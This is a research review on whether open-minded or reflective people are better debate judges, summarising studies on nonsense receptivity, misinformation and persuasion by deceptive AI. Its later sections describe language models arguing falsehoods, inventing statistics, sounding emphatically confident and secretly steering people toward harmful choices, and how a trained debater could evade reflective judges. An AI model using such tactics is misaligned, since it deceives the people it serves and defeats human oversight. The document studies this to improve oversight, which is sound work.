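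All six correlations between measures of apophenia and ratings of nonsense were positive, but only three were clearly different from zero. Australians who believed in the paranormal were worse at telling nonsense from real quotations. Canadian students who believed in the paranormal were about as good at this as other students, but were more inclined to call any sentence profound.

Ordinary Openness was almost unrelated to ratings of nonsense (−.05 in Australia and −.09 in Canada) and to the measures of apophenia. Some of its components seemed to help. Canadians with a stronger feeling for art and beauty gave the nonsense lower ratings and were better at telling it from real quotations. Australians who liked new experiences gave lower ratings to nonsense and real quotations alike. On this evidence, a curious or imaginative debate judge is not an obvious risk, but one who already sees hidden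 connections everywhere is a reason to worry.

### Can a mind be too open?

*Oberg's dictum*, named after the space engineer and historian James Oberg, is the saying that open-mindedness is a virtue, but our minds shouldn't be "so open that our brains fall out". *Skepticism and Open-mindedness* (Norton, 2020), an undergraduate thesis, tested this idea on 565 people. They filled in several openness questionnaires, including a seven-item AOT scale. They also rated nonsense sentences and reported their beliefs about conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and the paranormal.

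If the dictum is right, unfounded belief should rise more steeply among very open people, so a curve should fit the data better than a straight line. Norton found that curves explained at most another 0.8% of the variation. Only one was statistically significant, which could easily happen by chance with so many tests. The sample was probably large enough to detect a curve that explained about 1.4% more. The result is therefore evidence against a level of openness beyond which unfounded belief rises sharply, but the study could have missed a slight curve, and Norton would have preferred a larger sample.

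Norton also divided the openness measures into two groups, Imagination and Intellect, and put AOT in the Intellect group. People who scored higher on Imagination found the nonsense sentences slightly more profound. Intellect scores had no clear relationship with these ratings.

Another task in the same study had a more worrying result. Norton wrote meaningless captions for five works of art, and people who scored higher on either Imagination or Intellect tended to find the captions more profound. The two scores overlap heavily, so the result for Intellect may be due to Imagination. The task included no meaningful captions for comparison, so these participants may just have been generous about art. But the artwork gives readers something to connect the words to, as a debate does, and thoughtful people may be good at making such connections.

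### Nonsense in the language of science

An AI debater arguing about vaccines is more likely to use technical language than to talk about wholeness and infinity. In three further studies, researchers made scientific nonsense by replacing the main words in laws of physics with random entries from a physics glossary. One sentence included the phrase "magnetic sublimation through a stiff photon". Across the studies, 1,948 Americans rated how truthful the sentences were from 1 to 5.

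Two of the studies also included real laws of physics. Participants rated the real laws 3.01 on average and the nonsense 2.75, so they could hardly tell them apart. The two sets of ratings correlated at .62, which suggests that people were largely deciding how much to trust this kind of language in general.

Receptivity to scientific nonsense correlated .60 with receptivity to mystical nonsense, although the researchers had expected different people to fall for each. People with more faith in their intuition were more receptive to both. People who believed strongly in science were slightly more inclined to accept scientific nonsense (a correlation of .12), but were also better at telling it from real laws. Need for cognition, or how much people enjoy thinking, had no clear relationship with how much nonsense they accepted, but people who scored higher on it were better at telling nonsense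 from the real thing.

Reflection may help less here because readers lack the knowledge they need to spot the nonsense. Anyone who stops to ask how wholeness could quiet a phenomenon has a fair chance of noticing that the sentence is empty, but judging whether a photon can be stiff takes some physics. Basic scientific knowledge, such as knowing that the centre of the Earth is hot, did not help much either. Debate judges often have the same problem, since the debaters know more than they do.

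Other experiments resemble debate more closely because the jargon accompanies an argument. Lay readers more readily accept a poor scientific explanation when it includes irrelevant neuroscience, and even experienced readers have rated research summaries higher when the summaries included an irrelevant equation.

### Is nonsense really meaningless?

Dalton (2016), in *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me*, objects that Pennycook and colleagues decided in advance that their sentences were bullshit because a computer had generated them. A random sentence might still give a reader some insight, and then calling it profound would not be a mistake.

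Pennycook and colleagues replied in *It's still bullshit* (2016) that a sentence is bullshit because of how it was produced, not how a reader interprets it. They agreed that some readers may find such sentences profound, and said they had assumed this from the start. Bainbridge and colleagues add that one random sentence might happen to mean something, but a whole set of them is very unlikely to.

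The reply justifies the label but does not fully answer the objection, because participants rated how profound the sentences were, not how they were produced. A reader may have given a high rating because she worked hard to find an interpretation, as the instructions encouraged. That would be harmless with a poem, but a debate judge who did the same would be supplying the argument herself and giving the debater credit for it.

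### From a random sentence to a debater's argument

These experiments support the narrow claim that reflective people are somewhat better at noticing when a sentence is meaningless. People who are receptive to nonsense are also more likely to believe false news, so the tendency is not confined to mystical sentences. But judging a debate differs from rating random sentences in several ways, not all of which make the judge's job harder.

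If reflective judges reject vague statements, training will steer a deceptive debater away from vagueness and towards whatever those judges still accept. A website that generates random sentences doesn't adapt in this way, so the advantage reflective people have in judging its output could shrink when they judge a debater trained on their own verdicts.

The sentences also came with no supporting argument, so a participant who wondered what "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" meant was given no answer. A deceptive debater can give a judge more to think about by supplying a definition, an example and a quotation. Reflection exposes an empty sentence because it has no meaning to find, but a false claim supported by a detailed case may look better after some thought than it did at first.

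The participants, however, had no reason to be suspicious. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that people may assume the sentences in a psychology study are supposed to mean something. A debate judge knows that one of the debaters may be trying to deceive her. An opponent can also help her spot nonsense by asking what a stiff photon is, but she still has to notice when the reply doesn't answer the question, and none of these experiments tested whether people do.

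## Do open-minded people judge contested claims more accurately?

People who score high on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) tell true claims from false ones somewhat better than others do. The same does not clearly hold for people who are humble about their opinions or who score high on the personality trait Openness. This evidence comes from psychological research on misinformation, some of which measures AOT directly. The research examines how people judge claims that mean something definite and may be false, such as the claim that COVID-19 vaccines cause infertility. Most claims in a debate are of this kind, unlike a meaningless sentence about wholeness and infinity, which a judge can reject without knowing anything about the world.

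### Eighty claims and fifteen traits

Hubeny and colleagues provide the best evidence, because they measured accuracy, credulity and myside bias separately in the same people and then repeated the study on another topic. They also registered their hypotheses in advance. In the first study, 141 Democrats and 133 Republicans judged political headlines. In the second, 122 supporters and 100 opponents of COVID-19 vaccines, most of them British, judged statements about the vaccines. Participants first completed tests and questionnaires measuring 15 traits, including AOT, self-esteem and narcissism.

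Each set of 80 claims contained 20 true and 20 false headlines favoring each party, so nobody could score well just by siding with their own. A Democrat who called every pro-Democrat headline true and every pro-Republican headline false would accept half of the true headlines and half of the false ones, so her truth sensitivity, d′, would be zero.

The researchers first asked whether low truth sensitivity, a low acceptance threshold and myside bias each help to explain who accepts false claims. All three measures come from the same answers as the outcome, so the researchers used each person's answers to the odd-numbered claims to predict their answers to the even-numbered ones, and vice versa. Each weakness made its own contribution to the prediction in 23 of the 24 tests. A trait could therefore protect people in any of three ways, but the traits in these studies reliably helped only with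 truth sensitivity.

The table gives the correlations for six of the traits, with politics first and vaccines second. Values closer to zero than about .12 for politics or .13 for vaccines could easily be due to chance. A positive correlation with the acceptance threshold means people with more of the trait are more reluctant to call claims true.

| Trait | Accepting false claims | Truth sensitivity | Acceptance threshold | Myside bias |
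|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AOT | −.31 / −.36 | .28 / .37 | .15 / .08 | .13 / −.12 |
| Cognitive reflection | −.19 / −.27 | .30 / .32 | .02 / −.01 | .11 / −.12 |
| Intellectual humility | −.17 / −.01 | .10 / .07 | .11 / −.08 | −.09 / −.08 |
| Openness | −.06 / .03 | .03 / −.02 | .02 / .02 | .19 / .08 |
| Bullshit receptivity | .29 / .24 | −.25 / −.22 | −.14 / −.07 | −.25 / −.02 |
| Conspiracy mentality | .31 / .39 | −.14 / −.48 | −.23 / .06 | .01 / .26 |

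The correlations of .28 and .37 can be converted into how often people would pick the true claim out of a pair. Leaving myside bias aside, someone whose AOT score is one standard deviation above average would be right about 68% of the time in politics, compared with about 61% for someone one standard deviation below average. On vaccines, the figures would be about 85% and 75%. The real relationship is probably a little stronger, because measurement error weakens correlations. Correcting for the reliability of both scores would raise the correlations to about .37 and .45.

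In both studies, people with higher AOT scores were, if anything, slightly more reluctant to call claims true, so neither study supports the worry that open-minded people accept too much. Only the political result was statistically clear, and it weakened to .11 when the researchers adjusted for party.

Humble people accepted somewhat fewer false political headlines, but no fewer false claims about vaccines. Together, the two studies are compatible with anything from no link between humility and truth sensitivity to a small positive one of about .17. That is weaker than the link for AOT, which makes sense because people can know they could be wrong without knowing where. Openness had no relationship with truth sensitivity in either study, so curiosity and imagination don't seem to affect how well people judge whether a headline is true.

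### One trait behind four scores

AOT, cognitive reflection, bullshit receptivity and conspiracy mentality (a tendency to suspect secret plots) were all reliably linked to truth sensitivity. To test whether these were four separate influences or four signs of the same one, Hubeny and colleagues used a *bifactor model*, which splits a person's score on each measure into a part shared by all four measures and a part specific to that measure. The shared part predicted truth sensitivity in both studies. Some of the specific parts predicted it in one study, but none did in both.

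Hubeny and colleagues call the shared part *reflective open-mindedness*, a term from earlier research. It covers more than the habit of questioning one's first impressions, since a person scores high by stopping to check trick questions, approving of good standards of thinking, being unimpressed by nonsense and not being prone to see conspiracies. Anything that improves all four would produce the same statistical pattern. Intelligence is an obvious candidate, and they did not measure it. They also did not plan this analysis in advance, but it suggests that an AOT score predicts accuracy mainly because of what it shares with the other three measures.

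Pennycook and Rand had earlier found something similar from the opposite direction, in three online surveys of 1,606 participants that did not measure AOT. In the first survey, people rated the accuracy of six false news headlines and the profundity of random sentences, and took the Cognitive Reflection Test. They also said how familiar they were with 30 names and topics, six of which the researchers had invented. On average, participants claimed to recognise 38% of the invented ones, which is called *overclaiming*.

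A single factor linked all four measures. People who believed the false headlines also tended to find nonsense profound, claim knowledge they didn't have, and get the trick questions wrong. Pennycook and Rand suggest that this factor is reflexive open-mindedness, a tendency to accept claims without questioning them.

In the second and third surveys, which included real headlines, people high on this factor believed more headlines of both kinds, but especially false ones. The *loading* of a measure is roughly its correlation with the factor. In the second survey, the loadings were .53 for belief in false headlines and .31 for belief in real ones; in the third, they were .44 and .27. This suggests a mixture of credulity and poor discernment, since credulity alone should increase belief in both kinds equally. In the studies by Hubeny and colleagues, too, people who were receptive to nonsense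 were reliably worse at telling true from false, but not reliably more inclined to accept claims in general. Much of what looks like gullibility may therefore be difficulty telling good claims from bad ones.

### Trusting too much and too little

Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026) show why distrusting everyone is a bad way for a judge to avoid being fooled. In *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, they asked 634 people at Chilean universities, nearly all of them students, to judge 32 headlines about COVID-19. They also measured *naive scepticism*, the habit of dismissing scientists, governments and the official press without weighing the evidence.

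Naive sceptics had lower truth sensitivity, with correlations of −.24 for scepticism towards science and −.25 for scepticism towards government. Both kinds of scepticism also correlated with accepting more of the false headlines (.28 in each case). Cognitive reflection had a weak positive correlation with truth sensitivity (.18). These correlations may understate the real relationships, since participants accepted only about one in ten of the false headlines and most had little room to do better. Puebla and colleagues did not measure AOT either.

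In *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, Stanovich and Toplak compared open-mindedness directly with trust and distrust. They surveyed 682 Americans about long-standing conspiracy theories, some false and others describing plots that really happened. Participants also completed scales for *government credulity*, meaning uncritical acceptance of what the government says, and for belief in hidden forces that control events. The table shows how four attitudes correlated with belief in each kind of conspiracy theory, and with d′, a measure of how well participants told the two apart.

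| Attitude | Belief in false conspiracies | Belief in real conspiracies | Telling them apart (d′) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Belief in hidden forces | .77 | .49 | −.31 |
| Anti-establishment attitudes | .48 | .49 | −.04 |
| Government credulity | −.12 | −.35 | −.18 |
| AOT | −.38 | .04 | .36 |

Suspicious people believed more of the real conspiracies than trusting people did, but also more of the false ones. People who scored high on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) were more likely to reject the false conspiracies and no less likely to believe the real ones. They were also less inclined to believe in hidden forces (−.26) and less credulous about the government (−.19), but AOT was unrelated to anti-establishment attitudes (.03).

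Stanovich and Toplak call AOT a "one-edged sword" because it seems to avoid the trade-off between trust and suspicion. Caution alone cannot explain their result, since a cautious person would have doubted the real conspiracies too. But high scorers were better than others only at rejecting false claims, not at recognising real conspiracies, so the study gives no reason to think that AOT would help a judge accept a surprising truth.

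### Does open-minded thinking reduce myside bias?

A debate judge often has an opinion before the debate starts, and AOT is supposed to keep that opinion from biasing the judge. Baron, who named AOT, and his colleagues have described it as a "set of dispositions aimed at avoiding 'myside bias'". Hubeny and colleagues quote this description and report that their results conflict with it.

The researchers had predicted that people with higher AOT scores would show less myside bias. In politics, high scorers were slightly more biased towards their own side (a correlation of .13), but this difference largely disappeared (.05) when the researchers adjusted for party. On vaccines, high scorers were slightly less biased (−.12), which could be chance. The vaccine study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, since its data are compatible with a correlation as strong as −.25. But several earlier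 studies, which measured the bias in other ways, had also failed to find a benefit.

Perhaps the questionnaire is the problem. Baron and Streicher (2021) explain in *Generality of individual differences in actively open-minded thinking* that it measures how far people endorse standards for good thinking. People can easily forget those standards when their own side is losing. But the questionnaire also predicts how well people tell true claims from false ones, so those who endorse the standards must be doing something differently.

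Another proposal is that AOT reduces myside bias only for weakly held opinions. Hubeny and colleagues could not test this, because they had recruited people based on their party or their position on vaccines. Puebla and colleagues provide some indirect support. They cite an earlier study of vaccine claims and say that the only robust predictor of bias they know of is how confident people are in their beliefs. In the model of a judge with a starting opinion, confidence is the size of L₀, her log-odds before the debate. AOT questionnaires measure how people think opinions should be treated in general, so a person could score high while having one or two opinions that she would never give up. If the proposal is right, an open-minded judge would be fair about mask fabrics but much less fair about whatever she cares about most.

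Stanovich and Toplak seem to offer evidence on the other side. AOT scores correlated at .36 with liberal views in their survey, so they picked nine doubtful claims likely to appeal to liberals, including that Donald Trump's campaign had staged the attempt on his life in July 2024 and that most living white Americans are descended from slave owners. Liberals were more likely to agree with each of the nine. High AOT scorers were less likely to agree with five of them, and their scores made no clear difference on the other four. Stanovich and Toplak think that high scorers are better at setting aside their current beliefs while they consider something else, which they call *cognitive decoupling*.

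The result shows that AOT is more than another name for being liberal, but it is weaker evidence about myside bias, because a person who doubts every unproven claim would give the same answers. Stanovich and Toplak acknowledge this general scepticism in a footnote. To separate it from fairness, researchers would need doubtful claims that appeal to each side. Hubeny and colleagues used such claims and did not find the advantage in fairness. Some of the nine claims are also matters of interpretation, and for the one about slave owners the authors rely on answers from AI chatbots.

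AOT can help a biased judge even if it leaves her bias unchanged. Suppose two judges have the average myside bias from the political study, but one scores a standard deviation above average on AOT and the other a standard deviation below. Each chooses between a true claim that her side dislikes and a false one that it likes. The high scorer would be right about 50% of the time and the low scorer 42%. If the true claim were the one her side liked, the figures would be 82% and 77%. On vaccines, the high scorer would be right about 66% of the time when she disliked the truth and 95% when she liked it. Better discernment raises all the figures, but the high scorer still does about 30 percentage points worse when she dislikes the truth.

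Some psychologists fear that reflection makes myside bias worse. Dan Kahan, who studies how people reason about politically charged science, has argued that reflective people are better at defending what they already want to believe. Pennycook and Rand disagree, citing their earlier finding that reflective people were better at telling real headlines from false ones whether or not the headlines suited their politics. In the studies by Hubeny and colleagues, cognitive reflection had no reliable relationship with myside bias, so the results don't support Kahan's view, but they don't show that reflection reduces the bias either.

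In 2017, Kahan and colleagues proposed that science curiosity might succeed where reflection fails. They reported that science-curious people were more willing to read news stories that went against their political views, and that political polarisation increased with knowledge of science but not with curiosity. This makes curiosity a serious rival to AOT, because it predicts whether people seek out unwelcome information. But people can choose to read an article and still misjudge it. A debate judge also has less need to seek out opposing evidence, since one of the debaters will present it anyway.

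### Politics, prior knowledge and careless answers

The correlation between AOT and liberal views usually falls between .20 and .40, even with questionnaires that avoid the word "belief". Yilmaz and Saribay point out in *The relationship between cognitive style and political orientation* that its size also depends on how researchers measure thinking style and politics. If a study's false claims appealed mainly to conservatives, high AOT scorers would do well just because many of them lean left. Hubeny and colleagues avoided this by balancing their claims, and the link between AOT and truth sensitivity remained when they adjusted for party and attitudes to vaccines. In Stanovich and Toplak's survey, AOT also predicted the ability to tell real conspiracies from false ones better than liberal views did (.36 against .21). Politics is therefore unlikely to explain the main result, though Pennycook,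 Cheyne and colleagues (2020) conclude in *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence* that researchers still need to work out how attitudes to evidence interact with ideology.

Intelligence is harder to rule out. In earlier work on tests of rational thinking, Stanovich and Toplak found that AOT and cognitive ability together usually predicted performance better than cognitive ability alone. It is less clear whether this is also true of contested claims. *Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology* (Dolan, 2026) reports plans to investigate whether the benefits of AOT are a by-product of general intelligence.

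A reader may also know a headline is false because she has already seen a refutation. Hubeny and colleagues asked people to answer to the best of their knowledge, so the participants' truth sensitivity scores reflect knowledge as well as judgement. People who approve of weighing evidence may also follow better news sources. This matters for debate because the judge is supposed to know less than the debaters and cannot rely on having read the answer.

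Pennycook and Rand investigated a similar possibility for cognitive reflection by asking which headlines people had seen before. Reflective people had not seen more of them, and they were less likely to believe the false ones, whether familiar (a correlation of −.23 in the second survey) or unfamiliar (−.25). Removing the name of the news source made no difference, so reflective people were not just checking where a story came from and seem to have been judging its content. But general knowledge of politics would help people recognize an implausible headline even if they had never seen it. These results are also about reflection, and AOT could work differently.

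All the American and British participants in these studies came from paid online survey platforms. Someone who clicks at random will have a d′ near zero and get the trick questions wrong. She will also score near the middle of the AOT scale, at about 3.5 out of 6, which is well below the average of 4.6 in the political study. A few careless participants could therefore create a correlation between AOT and accuracy that has nothing to do with open-mindedness. To guard against this, Hubeny and colleagues included a long paragraph that told readers to leave the question below it blank. In the vaccine study, 72 of the 301 people who finished failed this check, and the researchers excluded them. Excluding them makes the correlation more trustworthy, but it now describes people who read instructions carefully. Debate judges would probably be more like them than like the general public.

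### Judging a claim that nobody defends

In all of these studies, people judged a bare claim. Nobody gave them reasons for it, replied to their doubts or asked them to reconsider. The results are therefore evidence about truth sensitivity for single claims, but not about responsiveness (λ), which is how far a person's judgment moves when somebody argues with her.

Pennycook and Rand acknowledge that their participants could read only the headlines, and that they don't know whether the same people would do better or worse with the full articles. Asking people whether a headline is accurate may also make them think harder. A debate judge is also asked to judge accuracy, so in this respect the studies resemble debate more than scrolling through social media.

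A debater can also repeat its claims. Pennycook and Rand describe earlier experiments in which reading a false headline once made people more likely to believe it later. Only 5% of first-time readers thought one such headline, about Trump banning television shows, was accurate, but a single previous reading doubled that share. The effect persisted even when a warning said that fact-checkers disputed the story. More reflective people believed fewer false headlines overall, but they were no less susceptible to repetition. A deceptive debater that restates its claim in every round may therefore gain as much from a reflective judge as from any other.

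A debate also gives the judge more to keep track of than a headline does. Puebla and colleagues had participants remember a five-digit number while judging some of the headlines. This slowed them down slightly but did not make them accept more false headlines. However, the headlines were easy, and remembering five digits is much less demanding than following two conflicting arguments.

The AOT questionnaire that Hubeny and colleagues used includes the statement "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their opinions". A false headline comes with no such evidence, so a person who follows this rule can consider only whether the claim is plausible. A deceptive debater, however, can supply as much apparent evidence as the judge is willing to read.

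## Who gives way when an AI argues for something false?

When capable AI models argue for a falsehood, they move many people towards the wrong answer. People who reflect more, or who know more about the topic, seem to move less. The effect of actively open-minded thinking (AOT) is less clear, because researchers have mostly measured other traits and because a person who moves a long way towards false answers may move just as far towards true ones.

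### A quiz with an unreliable adviser

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some people worked alone, and the rest chatted with a persuader, who was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose their assigned answer. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the partner's input "may or may not be helpful". The setup is close to consultancy, except that the quiz takers often knew something about the question themselves.

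A second study used another model, DeepSeek v3, and replaced the forecasting questions with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. The table shows how often quiz takers were right. The last two columns are rough calculations from these averages, with choosing the persuader's answer counted as accepting a claim.

| Persuader | Right when working alone | Right when persuader argues for the truth | Right when persuader argues for the falsehood | Truth sensitivity (d′) | Acceptance threshold (c) |
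|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Paid human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 1.09 | −0.23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 1.06 | −0.40 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 1.18 | −0.39 |

Claude raised quiz takers' accuracy by 12 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15 when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders changed accuracy by about 8 points in each direction. About half of the arguments were deceptive, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Quiz takers averaged 69% with Claude and 70% alone. With DeepSeek they averaged 71%, compared with 75% alone.

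In the first study, people who ignored their persuader would have had a d′ of 1.06 and a threshold of zero. Claude left d′ at 1.06 but lowered the threshold, which means the quiz takers were about as good as before at telling right answers from wrong ones but readier to accept whichever answer Claude was defending. DeepSeek also lowered the threshold, and it reduced d′ from 1.37 to 1.18. Adding a second debater should correct for a low threshold, but it cannot restore people's lost ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

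### Moving more and being fooled more

A trusting judge can be as good as a wary one at telling truth from falsehood, but she would look gullible in an experiment that included only lies. To show that open-minded people are especially vulnerable, researchers would have to test them on honest arguments too, and find that false arguments sway them more than they sway other judges but honest arguments don't sway them correspondingly more.

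People differ in how easily an AI misleads them. Among the quiz takers who faced Claude, the rate of giving way to deceptive arguments had a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. If everyone had been equally likely to give way on each question, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 23 points.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, saw this kind of difference in conversations with GPT-5. After each message, people rated their agreement with a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid", while the model argued against whichever side they leaned towards. The researchers sorted 84 people into two groups by how their ratings changed. The 44 people in one group barely moved, while the 40 in the other moved a long way early on and then drifted partly back. The sorting method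 will find groups even when people vary smoothly, so there may not be two distinct types. Even so, the drift back suggests that a debate judge who gives her verdict right after the first strong argument may be deciding when she is most persuaded. The claims they rated were matters of opinion, so we cannot tell whether the people who moved were fooled.

### Learning to distrust the adviser

Claude's lies became less effective as the quiz went on. At the first question, Claude was about 13 percentage points more persuasive than the human persuaders, and this lead shrank by about one point with each further question. DeepSeek's lead started at 7 points and shrank by 0.8 points per question. Most of the decline came from the deceptive arguments. The share of people who followed Claude to a wrong answer fell by 1.6 points per question, or about 14 points from first question to last. The share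 who followed it to a right answer fell by less than half a point per question, which could be chance. The human persuaders were as effective at the end as at the beginning.

Liu and colleagues suggest that people learned to discount Claude's arguments after catching it arguing for something false. They counted a catch whenever a quiz taker stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while the persuader argued for the wrong one. People followed Claude 61% of the time after a catch, compared with 73% otherwise. The analysis was exploratory, and people who catch a lie might be harder to persuade anyway. But if that explained the gap, the same gap should have appeared with human persuaders, and it did not.

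An open-minded person ought to be good at this kind of learning, since trust in an adviser is a belief that evidence can overturn. But that ability would help less in a debate between two copies of the same model, because distrusting the model gives the judge no reason to prefer either side.

Some of Claude's advantage may also come from how sure it sounded. It wrote about 70 words per chat, compared with 14 for the humans, and used more emphatic words such as "completely" and "totally". In a joint analysis of five wording features, only the emphatic words reliably helped to explain the advantage, accounting for about 1.4 of its nearly 8 points. A judge could learn to ignore that kind of confidence. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and Liu and colleagues cite evidence that newer models are more persuasive, so a current model may cause larger losses than those in the quiz.

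### False explanations

An AI can mislead people by explaining a wrong verdict. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a preregistered experiment in which nearly 600 people judged true and false news headlines and then received honest or deceptive feedback from an AI. Some saw only a verdict of true or false, and others also saw an explanation. Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines more than deceptive verdicts alone did, and they could change people's minds more than honest explanations could.

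Deceptive explanations worked less well when they were logically invalid, meaning that they had nothing to do with the headline. This fits research on nonsense, which finds that people who stop to think are somewhat better at noticing that a sentence is meaningless. But a skilled deceiver can avoid the problem by giving reasons that would support the conclusion if they were true.

Trust in AI and self-rated knowledge both affected how easily people were misled, but neither cancelled out the extra effect of a deceptive explanation. People who were confident in their knowledge were sometimes misled more easily, so asking people how much they know may be a poor way to choose judges.

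### Which tricks does reflection catch?

The most detailed evidence about cognitive reflection comes from *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* (Yeo, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sorted deceptive AI arguments into eight strategies, such as inventing facts, misusing authority and appealing to emotion. They had 602 people each read ten arguments of 250 to 300 words, written by Claude Sonnet 4, on topics such as lab-grown meat and self-driving cars. Most people saw a single strategy throughout, one group saw a mixture, and a control group saw arguments that used only facts. Participants rated their agreement with a claim on a seven-point scale before and after each argument.

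People moved much more when the argument opposed their view than when it supported it. When the argument used invented or selectively chosen facts, 70% of people who disagreed with it moved in the intended direction, compared with 35% of those who already agreed. Part of this gap probably comes from the scale, since people who already agree strongly have little room to agree more. The comparison with factual arguments is more useful. Manipulating information and exploiting uncertainty (for example, by challenging the reader to show that a feared future will not happen) both moved opposed readers significantly further than honest facts did.

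The researchers gave everyone a three-item version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. When the argument opposed their view, high scorers moved about 0.3 points less on the seven-point scale than low scorers. This average includes the control group, so some of the difference may reflect a general reluctance to change one's mind.

Reflection made the largest difference against two other strategies. High scorers moved about 1.7 points less when the argument contained attacks on opponents or distortions of their position, and about 0.8 points less when it relied on loaded words and metaphors. A careful reader can spot both tricks in the text. Yeo and colleagues do not report the same extra protection against the two strategies that moved people most. Knowing more about the topic helped against those instead. For example, one sample argument included the claim that reports of adverse reactions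 were 78% higher for imported drugs than for domestic ones, and a reader could not tell whether that was true by reflecting on the wording.

This is a problem for debate judges, who by design know less than the debaters. They need the honest debater to supply the missing knowledge, but a judge who cannot check the deceptive debater's figure may not be able to check the honest debater's correction either.

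The reasons participants gave for changing their minds are also troubling. 53% said the AI's answer felt like logical reasoning, and 49% said it had helped them see the problem from a new perspective. In a follow-up, ten people thought aloud as they read. One thought a statistic was absurdly high but found the argument plausible without it. Another explained, "I tried to see it from the other side," an attitude that would score well on a questionnaire on open-mindedness. Considering another perspective probably feels much the same to the reader whether or not the argument for it is honest.

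The experiment shows who responded to deceptive arguments, but not who ended up believing something false, because these topics have no agreed right answer. Yeo and colleagues chose them because many people had no firm opinion on them. A reader might rely on an invented figure and still reach a defensible view.

### An adviser with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to imagine themselves in everyday situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or handling a conflict with a friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. A neutral version of the model tried to help, while two manipulative versions secretly tried to steer people towards a harmful option.

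In the financial situations, people moved to a harmful option about 60% of the time with the manipulative versions. The rate for the neutral version was 28% according to the paper's results section and 36% according to its abstract. In the emotional situations, the rates were about 42% with the manipulative versions and about 13% with the neutral one. Giving the model a list of established psychological tricks made little difference, so a hidden aim was enough to sway people. Most participants described the manipulative versions as helpful.

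The researchers measured the Big Five personality traits, self-esteem, social support, attitudes to AI and susceptibility to social pressure. In the financial situations, people with lower self-esteem made more harmful switches, and there was a weaker sign (p = 0.09) that people who trusted AI did too. In the emotional situations, people who felt more bound by social norms did better. Sabour and colleagues do not single out openness as a predictor. With so many traits tested, one or two weak associations could easily arise by chance. The associations are also with harmful switches in general, some of which people made with the neutral version too.

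A person with low self-esteem may give way because she doubts that she is entitled to disagree. Intellectual humility might have a similar effect if it turned into deference, though this is speculation, since low self-esteem and humility are different things. The research on headlines could not address this possibility, because such a weakness appears only when somebody argues back.

### Why the studies disagree about traits

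Talk2AI, the longest of these projects, had a different result. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, had 770 Italian adults hold four weekly conversations with one of four language models. Each person kept to one topic: climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. People reported more opinion change if they trusted language models, were agreeable and extraverted, or had a higher need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thought.

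In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found little sign that personal characteristics affected how far a model moved people's attitudes. Their preregistered experiment asked 1,523 Americans to consider proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Some discussed a proposal with a model instructed to argue for one side, which moved their attitudes by more than 10 percentage points compared with conversations in which the model had no such instructions. Familiarity with language models, news consumption and interest in politics made no clear difference to the size of the shift.

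| Study | What the AI argued for | Traits that mattered | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Media Lab | True or false verdicts on headlines | Trust in AI, self-rated knowledge | None named |
| Yeo and colleagues | Either side of an open question, mostly by deception | Low cognitive reflection, low topic knowledge | Trust in AI |
| Sabour and colleagues, financial choices | Harmful options | Low self-esteem | Trust in AI (p = 0.09) |
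| Carrillo and colleagues | No assigned falsehood | Trust in AI, agreeableness, extraversion, need for cognition | Age |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | One side of a policy | Party identification | Familiarity with AI, news, interest in politics |

Much of the conflict comes from how the researchers measured changes of mind. In Talk2AI, people said how much the conversation had changed their views, and Carrillo and colleagues treat the answer as a sense of having been influenced rather than a lasting change of belief. The same people's ratings of their conviction in their original position stayed fairly stable over the four weeks. People who trust an AI may just be more willing to say it influenced them.

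The results on trust may not conflict either. Yeo et al. and Sabour et al. both found effects too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so trust could still have a small effect.

The findings on prior opinions conflict. Readers of the deceptive arguments shifted their views more when the argument opposed their prior opinion, whereas voters shifted less when the model argued against their own party. This is probably because people hold party positions more firmly than opinions about lab-grown meat.

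### When enjoying an argument becomes a risk

The Talk2AI result for need for cognition is surprising, because in the research on nonsense, people who enjoyed thinking were no more receptive to empty scientific language and were better at telling it from real laws of physics. Perhaps the Talk2AI participants who enjoyed thinking were more engaged by the conversations. Participants had to write at least 50 words about their position, and the website prompted them to ask for details and challenge the model's claims. Someone who enjoys doing this will probably consider more of what the model says and feel more changed by it.

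Psychologists often distinguish between persuasion that comes from weighing the reasons for a claim and persuasion that comes from cues such as fluency and a confident tone. People with a high need for cognition, who enjoy thinking hard, are more likely to weigh the reasons. That protects them from a speaker who merely sounds impressive, but not necessarily from one who reasons validly from false premises. They may also talk with a deceiver for longer, which gives it more chances to mislead them.

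A simple example shows when this becomes dangerous. Suppose a judge initially gives the true answer a 73% chance, which is log-odds of +1, and then hears only from an adviser arguing for the false answer. Each argument she finds sound lowers her log-odds by 0.3, and each one she sees through raises them by 0.3 because it discredits the adviser. If she sees through three arguments in ten, then on average she falls to 68% after two arguments and 45% after ten. If she sees through seven in ten, she rises on average to 90% after ten arguments.

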